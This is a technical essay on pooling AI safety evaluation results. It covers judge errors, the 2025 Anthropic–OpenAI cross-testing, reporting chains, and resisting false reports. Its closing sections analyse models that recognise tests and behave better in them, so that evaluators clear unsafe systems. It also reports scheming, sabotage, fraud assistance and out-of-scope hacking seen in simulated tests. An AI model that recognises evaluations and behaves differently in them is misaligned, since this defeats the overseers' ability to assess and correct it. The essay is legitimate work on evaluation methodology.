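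Evaluators with different judges can seem to disagree about a system when they have seen the same behaviour. Suppose a second evaluator's judge detects 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 15%. This evaluator would observe a failure rate of 37.5%, compared with the first evaluator's 21.5%. If each runs 200 tests, the uncertain likelihood ratio for "these are the same system" is about 0.02, so they would conclude they had tested different systems. If both use the first judge, they both observe about 21.5%, and the ratio is about 10. They would then agree, but both rates would be 8.5 points too low.

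### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several studies have found that the mistakes of judges from different companies overlap heavily, so having each evaluator use a different judge would limit the damage less than if the mistakes were unrelated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

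Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which model it is marking.

Shared errors made the majority vote less accurate in Kohli's panel of nine judges. The majority was right on 72% of items, compared with a prediction of about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

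In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reported results for newer models. The judges chose the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 general pairs and 300 pairs about safety. The effective number of judges comes from the formula for correlated averages in the previous section.

| Judges | Average accuracy, general / safety (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy (%) |
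|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92 / 71 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 93 / 68 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 / 68 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 90 / 67 |
| Those six and five small open models | 78 / 67 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 3.8 / 3.1 | 92 / 71 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but together they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was less accurate than the average member. Adding five much weaker judges improved accuracy on the safety pairs, because the weak judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong judges' errors on the general pairs. On the general pairs, however, the three leading models alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed group of eleven.

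Treating correlated votes as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared systems using ten judges, made up of five open models with two prompt styles each. In up to 28% of these comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

None of these studies used agent transcripts, so the correlations could differ in tests like the network's third exercise. But the network's judges often made the same type of mistake, accepting a harmful response because it contained a warning. Five evaluators with five different judges would probably share some of that error.

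### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

An evaluator that knows the judge's detection and false-alarm rates can reverse the formula:

$$\hat p=\frac{o-a}{d-a}$$

In the example, (0.215 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) gives back the true rate of 30%. This is a standard correction for medical tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt to AI judges. The evaluator estimates d and a from a small sample that people have also marked, and this adds to the uncertainty. If the sample contains m₁ real failures and m₀ passes, and the judge alone marks n further tests, the variance is approximately

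$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(d-a)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,d(1-d)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_0}\right]$$

Judging more tests shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels. Dividing by (d − a)² magnifies all three when the judge is poor.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not use d or a. It subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample from the judged failure rate on the large set of tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance of this estimate, which for pass/fail tests works out to o(1 − o)/n + (e − (o − p)²)/m, where e is how often the judge and the humans disagree and m is the number of human labels.

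Suppose the evaluator has 100 human labels, including 30 failures, and the judge marks another 1,000 tests.

| Method | 95% margin around 30% |
|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | ± 9.0 points |
| Correction with estimated d and a | ± 12.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 8.0 points |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference does slightly better than ignoring it, but the 1,000 judged tests add only as much information as about 28 more human labels. If the judge detected 90% of failures, the same tests would add as much as about 144 labels.

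Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using the same human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on failures and passes, and the number of judged tests is unlimited, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the failure rate is 50%, which is the most favourable case. In the third exercise, the judges averaged about 77% and 72%. Lee and colleagues also tried seven judges on human votes about chatbot responses. None was accurate enough, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

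The two methods also make different assumptions. Suppose the evaluator adds failures to its labelled sample until they make up half of it. The judge's average error on that sample is −17.5 points, and prediction-powered inference would correct the 21.5% figure to 39%. The formula with d and a still gives 30%, because those rates do not depend on the mix of passes and failures. But neither method gives the right answer if the judge detects a smaller share of the new system's failures than of those in the sample. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each judge separately for every model it marks.

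The human-labelled sample is sparse, like the reference results from known unsafe systems. If a system fails 10% of its tests, 100 labels include only about ten failures, so an estimated detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels. At a 10% failure rate, there is a 21% chance that 15 labels include no failures, which would leave the evaluator with no evidence about how many failures the judge misses.

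Adding judges makes this shortage worse. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel can provide more information but also takes more labels to calibrate. An evaluator with 100 labels may do better calibrating one judge well than learning the error patterns of ten. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes letting a judge's error rates differ between groups of responses. This would suit the third exercise, where the judge erred in opposite directions on malicious requests and hidden instructions, though each group would need enough labels of its own.

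### Comparable results and common errors

The network adopted its new name in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. In July 2026, it met in Seoul and released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more such guidance, especially on agents, but mentions no fourth joint exercise.

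In the document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep these records:

- the versions of the model and the evaluation code, and the company serving the model
- the prompts and settings, including those the evaluators tried and dropped
- full logs of the tested model's work and of the judge's marking

It also recommends running each item several times, because answers can vary even at temperature zero. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of items and report results on another. They should check judges against human marks on a representative sample, and might also use several judges or prediction-powered inference. If evaluators shared the logs, another institute could mark the same responses with its own judge, without running the model again.

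The document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most of the work in the second and third exercises is outside its scope. The network notes, however, that many of the practices also apply to agents.

Using the same judges for every model, as the network advises, makes comparisons fairer. Suppose one evaluator tests a system that fails 30% of the time, using a judge that detects 60% of failures, and measures a failure rate of 21.5%. Another tests a system that fails 10% of the time, using a judge that detects 90% of failures but raises more false alarms, and measures 22.5%, so the safer system looks slightly worse. If both evaluators used the first judge, they would measure 21.5% and 10.5% and rank the systems correctly.

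But a decision about release may depend on the failure rate itself. If the limit were 25%, everyone using the first judge would agree that the 30% system was acceptable. A shared judge therefore works well for ranking systems if it is about equally accurate on all of them. Evaluators still need human labels to find out how often each system really fails.

Evaluators should pick responses for human marking at random from all responses, not only from those on which their judges disagree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items but wrong on 29 of them, and people who checked only the disagreements would have missed these errors.

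## Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's models, 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. Unlike the government institutes in their joint tests, the two companies did not plan the tests together. In the theory's terms, this was a network of two evaluators who each sent the other one message.

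### What the companies tested

In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two reason in text before they answer. OpenAI ran the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, with reasoning switched on in most tests. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

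| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | A user tries to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores |
| Conflicting instructions | A user tries over several turns to talk the model out of its instructions | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models |
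| Tutoring | A student tries to get answers from a tutor who should only guide | Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it |
| Facts | Questions about people and other subjects, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more false answers |
| Scheming | 13 simulated tasks that tempt an agent to break rules and lie about it, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates |

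Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Many of its tests were long simulated conversations. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it compared notes because such scenarios can vary in too many ways for one team to explore them all.

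Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the others to help with misuse, including drug synthesis and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

The two companies' results seem to conflict in places. In OpenAI's tests, o4-mini resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the Claude models, but in Anthropic's tests it did worse than they did on misuse. OpenAI found that o3 seldom refused factual questions, but in Anthropic's tests it often refused even fairly harmless requests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. All of these findings could be correct, because a model may answer nearly every question about history and still tend to refuse requests that sound criminal.

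### Why the results cannot be pooled

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. It also said it aimed to explore what models might attempt, not to estimate how likely harm is in real use. Neither company could therefore turn the other's results into a belief in a shared hypothesis.

Even a simple test needs an agreed definition of failure. Suppose a cautious model refuses 70 of 100 factual questions and gets half of the rest right, while a bold model answers all 100 and also gets half right. (OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly equal ratios of correct to incorrect answers on one of its factual tests.)

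| What counts as a failure | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer | 15% | 50% |
| A false answer, counting only the questions attempted | 50% | 50% |
| Anything except a correct answer | 85% | 50% |

Whether the cautious model is better than, equal to or worse than the other depends on how failure is defined. Two evaluators who saw the same transcripts but reported only a failure rate could therefore disagree completely about which model is better.

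The choice of test items also matters. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had developed while attacking particular models. Suppose two models each fail 10% of possible prompts, their failures are unrelated, and testers collect 100 prompts that the first model failed. The first model would fail nearly all of them again and the second only about ten, though the two are equally unsafe. The first model's results would be misleading reference data for judging the second.

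OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, yet found almost no difference between the two companies' models. It cautioned that a few tasks could dominate the averages. For example, if a model schemes in 8% of runs on average across 13 tasks, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between tasks, the standard error in estimating its average rate on similar tasks is 15/√13, or 4.2 points. If all 1,300 runs were independent, it would be 0.8 points, so the runs give about as precise an estimate as 43 independent ones would.

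OpenAI's automatic grader was less accurate on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed only lawful criteria for choosing tenants. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test.

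To make such results poolable, each company would have to publish:

- the hypotheses it is comparing, and what counts as a failure under each
- the number of runs and failures for every item and every model, instead of only averages
- results of the same tests on reference systems whose category is known
- human marks for a random sample of each model's responses
- the test items, or enough detail to show which ones overlap and which models they were designed to defeat

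A reader could then calculate an uncertain likelihood ratio from each company's tests and correct it for the grader's errors. If the tests and reference data were independent, the reader could multiply the two ratios.

The lack of repeated exchange is a smaller problem. If two evaluators have no new results and each gives the other's beliefs the same weight as its own, they agree after one round of averaging. The convergence theorems require repeated exchange because they cover larger networks and results that keep arriving.

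### A second exchange that did not happen

Neither company had published a second exchange by early December 2026. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement for another exchange earlier that year. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

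Ehsan (2026) reports second-hand, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A written warning from a rival might increase a company's legal liability if it released the model anyway, so a developer may have reasons to avoid hearing what another evaluator believes.

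In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Researchers also test other companies' models without an exchange between the companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in simulated settings.

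### Who tells whom what in 2026

Most links between AI evaluators in 2026 start or end with a developer, because only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model.

| From | To | What passes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Government institute | Access to some models, sometimes before release | Findings, sometimes before publication |
| Developer | Auditor or contractor | Access under contract | Findings, on terms still under discussion |
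| Developer | Public | Safety policies, selected results and release decisions | Nothing regular |
| Developer | State government | Safety policies and incident reports | Possible fines |
| Government institute | Public | Reports on some models | Nothing regular |
| Developer | Another developer | Test results, in 2025 | Test results, in 2025 |

Developers differ in their links to government institutes. According to NIST, the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and gave the company their findings before it released the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. By September 2026, the institute reportedly would not get to test new models from either company (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

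Private auditors are becoming more important. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is also unclear who will control what the auditors publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed controlling safety reports themselves, and evaluators warn that this threatens their independence (Antonelli, 2026, *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*).

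The public learns mainly what developers choose to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These policies therefore don't supply the shared list of hypotheses that evaluators would need.

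California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These reports could become valuable reference data because they identify systems that have caused harm. But they describe harm after release, and evaluators could use them only if they had access to the reports and still had test results for the systems involved.

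Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside a review by METR, an independent evaluator. An outside reviewer can find errors in an argument, but if the reviewer relies on the developer's tests, their agreement adds little new evidence about the system. Replication, unlike review, requires someone else to run the tests, which outsiders can do only if they have both the test items and the model.

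### What one-way links do

Someone who only listens can end up with the source's belief, whatever their own tests show. Suppose a university group follows the log-linear rule and gives half its weight to itself and half to a developer. The developer is fixed at log-odds of c that the system is unsafe, listens to nobody and has no new results. If the system is in fact unsafe, each of the group's tests adds 0.154 on average, so its expected log-odds x settle where

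$$x=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12c+0.154,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=c+0.308$$

If the developer puts the odds that the system is safe at 20 to 1, the group settles at about 15 to 1 that it is safe, however many tests the group runs. Without the developer, the group would typically have reached odds of 100 to 1 that the system is unsafe after 30 tests. The group keeps averaging in the developer's old belief, which cancels almost everything the group learns.

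The outcome changes if the developer gives even a small weight to the group's belief. With a weight of 5%, the group has one-eleventh of the long-run influence, and both parties take a little over 500 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the system is unsafe.

The group could also avoid the problem by counting the developer's conclusion once, as a starting belief, and then relying on its own results. It would need about 50 tests to move from 20 to 1 odds that the system is safe to 100 to 1 odds that it is unsafe. Readers who run no tests and hear only from developers cannot correct an error that the developers share.

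### When evaluators reveal only decisions

Outsiders can see from a release what a developer decided, but not how confident it was. Suppose five evaluators each object to a release only if they are at least 80% sure that the system is unsafe. If each has independent evidence supporting odds of 2 to 1 that it is unsafe, or 67%, none of them objects. An outsider sees five approvals, even though the combined evidence supports odds of 32 to 1 that the system is unsafe.

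*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies what happens when such decisions continue indefinitely. In each period, every member of a network makes a private observation, sees its neighbours' previous actions and then chooses an action. A member's probability of making a mistake after t periods falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r is its learning rate.

The main theorem limits how fast the slowest member can learn. This limit depends on how informative each member's own observations are, but not on the number of members, the shape of the network or the rules they follow. It holds for Bayesian and non-Bayesian members, even if their observations are correlated.

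For a lone evaluator comparing failure rates of 30% and 10%, the chance of error eventually halves about every 20 tests. If twenty evaluators each ran one independent test per round and shared all their results, it would halve about every round, and adding more evaluators would keep speeding up their learning. If they shared only their decisions, there would be a limit to how fast the slowest evaluator could learn, however many were added.

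The ceiling comes from a conflict between acting correctly and informing others. If four colleagues approve a system, an evaluator with mild doubts will probably make fewer mistakes by approving it too, but its approval reveals nothing about its own tests. If evaluators become too reluctant to break with the majority, the group may keep approving an unsafe system forever. An evaluator that more often acts on its own doubts gives the others more information but makes more mistakes.

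Brandl also shows that some rules come arbitrarily close to the ceiling in a large, strongly connected group. If everyone sees everyone else's decisions, each member can follow its own evidence when it is very strong and otherwise copy the most popular decision. Letting members see their neighbours' observations also helps. For rational members with independent observations, the ceiling then depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood.

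These results concern the long run, and five evaluators deciding once about a release are closer to the example with the 80% threshold. Brandl also assumes that each member knows which action every other member would consider best in every state of the world. AI evaluators often lack this knowledge because developers rarely say how much risk they accept. A developer might release a system because it thinks the system is safe or because it tolerates more danger than its critics do. Publishing a probability with each decision would remove much of this ambiguity.

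### When reports change on the way

Most people hear about an evaluation through several intermediaries, as with the abandoned deal. According to the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the companies came close to a deal. According to the headline in 华尔街见闻, they are in talks, while Ehsan, relying on a summary of the coverage, says the deal died.

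Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, model this process as a game of telephone. Each original source learns whether something is true, with some chance of error, and passes on a one-word message through a chain of people. At every step, "unsafe" may change to "safe" with probability a, and "safe" may change to "unsafe" with probability b. After T steps, counting the source's own observation as the first, the probability of hearing "unsafe" is higher if the system really is unsafe, by

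$$M^T,\qquad M=1-a-b$$

If a is 20% and b is 5%, M is 0.75, and only 32% of the original difference remains after four steps. A listener who knows a and b can make up for this with more sources. The number needed after T steps is proportional to 1/M^(2T), which is about 10 for four steps and 100 for eight. If messages can also get lost, the number grows faster.

More sources may not help a listener who doesn't know the error rates. The table shows the share of "unsafe" messages after four steps. Intermediaries who soften reports have the error rates above, and those who exaggerate have the same rates reversed.

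| Intermediaries | System is unsafe | System is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to soften | 45% | 14% |
| Tend to exaggerate | 86% | 55% |

Suppose half of all messages read "unsafe". The system may be unsafe and the intermediaries may be softening the results, or it may be safe and they may be exaggerating. If the listener thinks the intermediaries could be doing either, or anything in between, then any share between 45% and 55% fits both explanations, and the listener can't tell which is right even with an unlimited number of independent chains.

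Jackson and colleagues prove that even slight uncertainty about the ratio of the two error rates limits what a listener can learn, and that this learning shrinks to nothing as chains grow longer. This holds even for a perfect Bayesian who knows how long the chains are. People who start with the same belief can also end up with different ones if they are at different distances from the sources.

AI evaluation results usually pass through few intermediaries, and anyone can read the original report if it is public. Distortion is a more serious problem when findings are confidential. A minister's office might hear an official's summary of an institute's briefing on a contractor's report. The office could estimate the distortion by comparing a few summaries with the full reports.

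### Selective reports

An evaluator can mislead others by publishing only some of its accurate results. Suppose a safe system fails 10% of tests and an unsafe one fails 30%. If an evaluator runs several batches of ten tests and publishes only one batch with no failures, how strongly that batch suggests the system is safe depends on how many batches the evaluator ran.

| Batches run | How much one clean batch raises the odds of "safe" |
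|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times |
| 5 | 6.6 times |
| 20 | 2.3 times |

With twenty batches, even an unsafe system has a 44% chance of producing at least one clean batch. Readers can correct for the selection only if they know the number of batches. If evaluators register their tests in advance, others can see which results are missing. Auditors' contracts could also guarantee them the right to publish all results, or at least to say how many they have withheld.

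### Rules that tolerate false reports

The convergence theorem of Hare and colleagues assumes that everyone reports truthfully. Under the log-linear rule, a single false report can reverse the group's conclusion. Suppose five evaluators have equal influence and four of them put the odds at 100 to 1 that a system is unsafe. If the fifth claims odds of a trillion to 1 that it is safe, the group ends up with odds of about 6 to 1 that it is safe.

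One defence is to discard extreme reports. If at most f of an evaluator's neighbours might report falsely, the evaluator can drop the f highest and f lowest log-odds and average the rest. Any false report that survives has at least one honest report above it and one below, because there are at most f − 1 other false reports. The average therefore stays within the range of the honest beliefs. The evaluator needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours to have any reports left to average. In the example, each honest evaluator would drop the trillion-to-1 report and remain at 100 to 1.

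In another family of rules, each evaluator keeps a private belief based only on its own tests. For each hypothesis, it then adopts the lowest of this belief and its neighbours' latest beliefs, and rescales the results to sum to one. When everyone is honest and has exact likelihood models, the group rejects a false hypothesis at least as fast as its best-informed member would alone. But a single liar could eliminate the true hypothesis by reporting a belief in it near zero. To prevent this, an evaluator can discard the f lowest reports for each hypothesis before taking the minimum. Its neighbours can then make it reject a hypothesis only if at least f + 1 of them report low beliefs.

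Both defences need several evaluators that can detect the same danger. To withstand f false reports, an evaluator with no useful test of its own must hear from f + 1 honest evaluators that have one. Because any f of the evaluators it hears from might be dishonest, it needs 2f + 1 in total. Each danger therefore requires three such evaluators if one might be lying, or five if two might be.

This is demanding for a network of five to ten evaluators. Suppose they have to cover four dangers, such as biology, hacking, fraud and sabotage. Protection against one false report requires three evaluators per danger, or twelve assignments in total, so each of five evaluators would have to test for two or three dangers. Protection against two false reports requires five evaluators per danger, or twenty assignments, so all five would have to test for everything, while ten evaluators would have to test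 for only two dangers each.

Filtering methods also need many links between evaluators. In a ring where each evaluator hears from only one other, nobody can filter anything. A liar may tell different colleagues different things. Computer scientists have known since 1980 that a group exchanging private messages needs more than three times as many members as liars to guarantee agreement, so a group of ten can tolerate at most three liars. Publishing every belief where all members can see it prevents a liar from telling different stories.

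Filters can also discard the most important report. If only one evaluator can detect flaws that a system plants in code, a filter can't distinguish its warning from a liar's false alarm. In the institutes' scores from November 2024, dropping the highest and lowest of the first GSM8K scores would have removed Singapore's faulty 89.9% and left the UK's 94.8%. But on SQuAD2.0, the same rule would have removed the US score of 82.7, which came from the most carefully tuned prompt. An extreme report is therefore a reason to examine the transcripts before discarding it.

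The number f should count every report that one party can influence, even if nobody lies outright. If a developer can edit or withhold the reports of three contractors, f is at least three, and the group needs seven evaluators for each danger. Evaluators can also make the same mistake honestly. Three who use the same faulty grader may outvote two who read the transcripts, and a filter that allows for only one false report will not prevent this.

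## A system that recognises tests or changes between them

Filters can protect a group from a few evaluators that report falsely, but they don't help if every evaluator reports accurately and the system behaves better in tests than in use. Some AI models can now often tell that a task is a test, and evaluators that all use recognisable tests will make the same error. Pooling also goes wrong if the system changes between tests, because the evaluators' results then describe different versions of it.

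### How often the Astra models recognise tests

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 with a safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). As Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were already high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these figures for how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test:

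| Setting | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

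Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments. In one, the model falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and the model often suspected that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In the theory's terms, the likelihood ratio of such results is close to 1.

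For the simulated coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Each model wrote a new final turn while another model imitated the tools.

These figures count only what a model writes down. OpenAI warns elsewhere that reasoning about grading and monitoring may become less visible during training. GPT-6 Astra also writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes almost none, so it may recognise more tests than it mentions.

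Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. On the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Recognition that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, though recognition they did not write down still could.

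Suspecting a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where it sometimes attacked open-source projects that were not part of the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it thought it could do no real harm, the test would exaggerate the danger.

### Why the whole group clears an unsafe system

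Suppose a system fails a share p of tasks in use. It recognises a share r of its tests, regardless of how hard they are, and fails a share q of those. The observed failure rate is

$$o=(1-r)\,p+r\,q$$

If a system fails 30% of the time in use but recognises 70% of tests and never fails those, its observed failure rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. This is close to the 10% the evaluators expect from a safe system. The table shows how the outcome depends on r when q is zero and the evaluators use their usual likelihood models of 30% and 10%.

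| Tests recognised | Observed failures | Group's conclusion | Average rounds to odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Unsafe | 30 |
| 20% | 24% | Unsafe | 63 |
| 50% | 15% | Safe | 94 |
| 70% | 9% | Safe | 35 |
| 90% | 3% | Safe | 22 |

The group's conclusion changes from unsafe to safe when an unsafe system recognises about 38% of tests. Above that rate, the better the system recognises tests, the faster the group becomes certain that it is safe. At 70%, the group takes about 35 rounds to clear the unsafe system, fewer than the 40 it would need for a system that really fails 10% of the time.

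The result that Nedić and colleagues proved for groups whose models do not fit the data explains why. If P is the distribution that an evaluator actually observes, each test changes the log-odds of "safe" over "unsafe" on average by

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{unsafe})-D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{safe})$$

In the example, this is 0.130 − 0.001, or about 0.13. With any number of hypotheses, beliefs settle on the one that minimises

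$$\sum_j w_j\,D_{KL}\!\left(P^j\,\|\,\ell^j_\theta\right)$$

where w is an evaluator's influence and ℓ its likelihood model, provided one hypothesis fits best. The formula contains what evaluators observe in tests, and nothing about how the system behaves in use.

More tests and more evaluators both reduce the random error in the observed failure rate, but that rate stays around 9%. An evaluator that uses the result of 100 tests to estimate the failure rate in use has a typical error of 21.2 percentage points. Twenty evaluators with 100 independent tests each have a typical error of 21.0 points. An office that held five evaluators' raw results would only reach the wrong conclusion faster, with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour after about seven rounds.

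The uncertain likelihood ratio does not reveal the problem either. If 1 of the 10 reference tests for "safe" was a fail, a system with an observed failure rate of 9% ends with a score of 4.2 for that hypothesis, close to the 4.3 for a system that really fails 10% of the time.

### Adding the missing hypothesis

The evaluators could add a third hypothesis, that the system is unsafe but recognises 70% of tests. Such a system would fail 9% of tests and a safe one would fail 10%, so separating the two hypotheses at odds of 100 to 1 takes about 8,000 tests. If safe systems also failed 9% of tests, no number of tests could separate them. The group therefore needs evidence other than failure rates on these tests.

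Reference systems can partly correct for this, because if known unsafe systems also recognise tests, their results already include the effect. Running the same judge on reference systems allows for the judge's errors in much the same way. But newer systems may recognise more tests. Suppose the reference systems, safe and unsafe, recognise 28% of tests and never fail those. The likelihood models then use failure rates of 21.6% for "unsafe" and 7.2% for "safe". A new unsafe system that recognises 70% of tests has an observed failure rate of 9%, which is closer to the rate for safe systems, so the group clears it after about 84 rounds.

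Evaluators can also discard every test in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. This works if the model mentions every test it recognises. But suppose it recognises 70% of all tests and mentions only 50% of all tests. Evaluators then discard half their data, and the model has silently recognised two-fifths of the remaining tests, so the observed failure rate is 18%. That is still slightly closer to 10% than to 30% in KL divergence.

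### Tests that look like real work

A system that recognises only 9.6% of tests, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the replayed coding tasks, would have an observed failure rate of about 27% in the example. The evaluators would reach the right answer in about 40 rounds instead of 30.

OpenAI checked the realism of its replays by showing another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and the replay of a task and asking which was real. Sol chose GPT-6 Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. But the agent doing the task may notice more than this judge did. In UK AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation.

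Realistic tasks rarely provoke serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 34 severe flags were 0.063% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even an evaluator that knew both rates exactly would need about 19,000 tasks to identify the safer model at odds of 100 to 1. A test designed to tempt a model needs far fewer runs, but it may be easier for the model to recognise. Replays also cover only the kinds of work that people have already given to a model.

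Comparing results from recognisable and realistic tests may be more useful than using either alone. Suppose a system recognises 70% of one set of tests and 20% of another, with 200 tests in each. It would typically fail 18 of the first and 48 of the second, a difference of about four standard errors. The second set might be harder, so evaluators should use the same requests in both sets and change only the setting around them. They would also have to compare failure counts instead of averaging beliefs.

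### Evidence from real use

A system's record in use is the most direct evidence of how it behaves, because there is no test for it to recognise. Evaluators can collect some of this evidence before a full release. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-6 Astra's use within the company before making it more widely available there as a coding agent. OpenAI also monitors the released model's use of tools.

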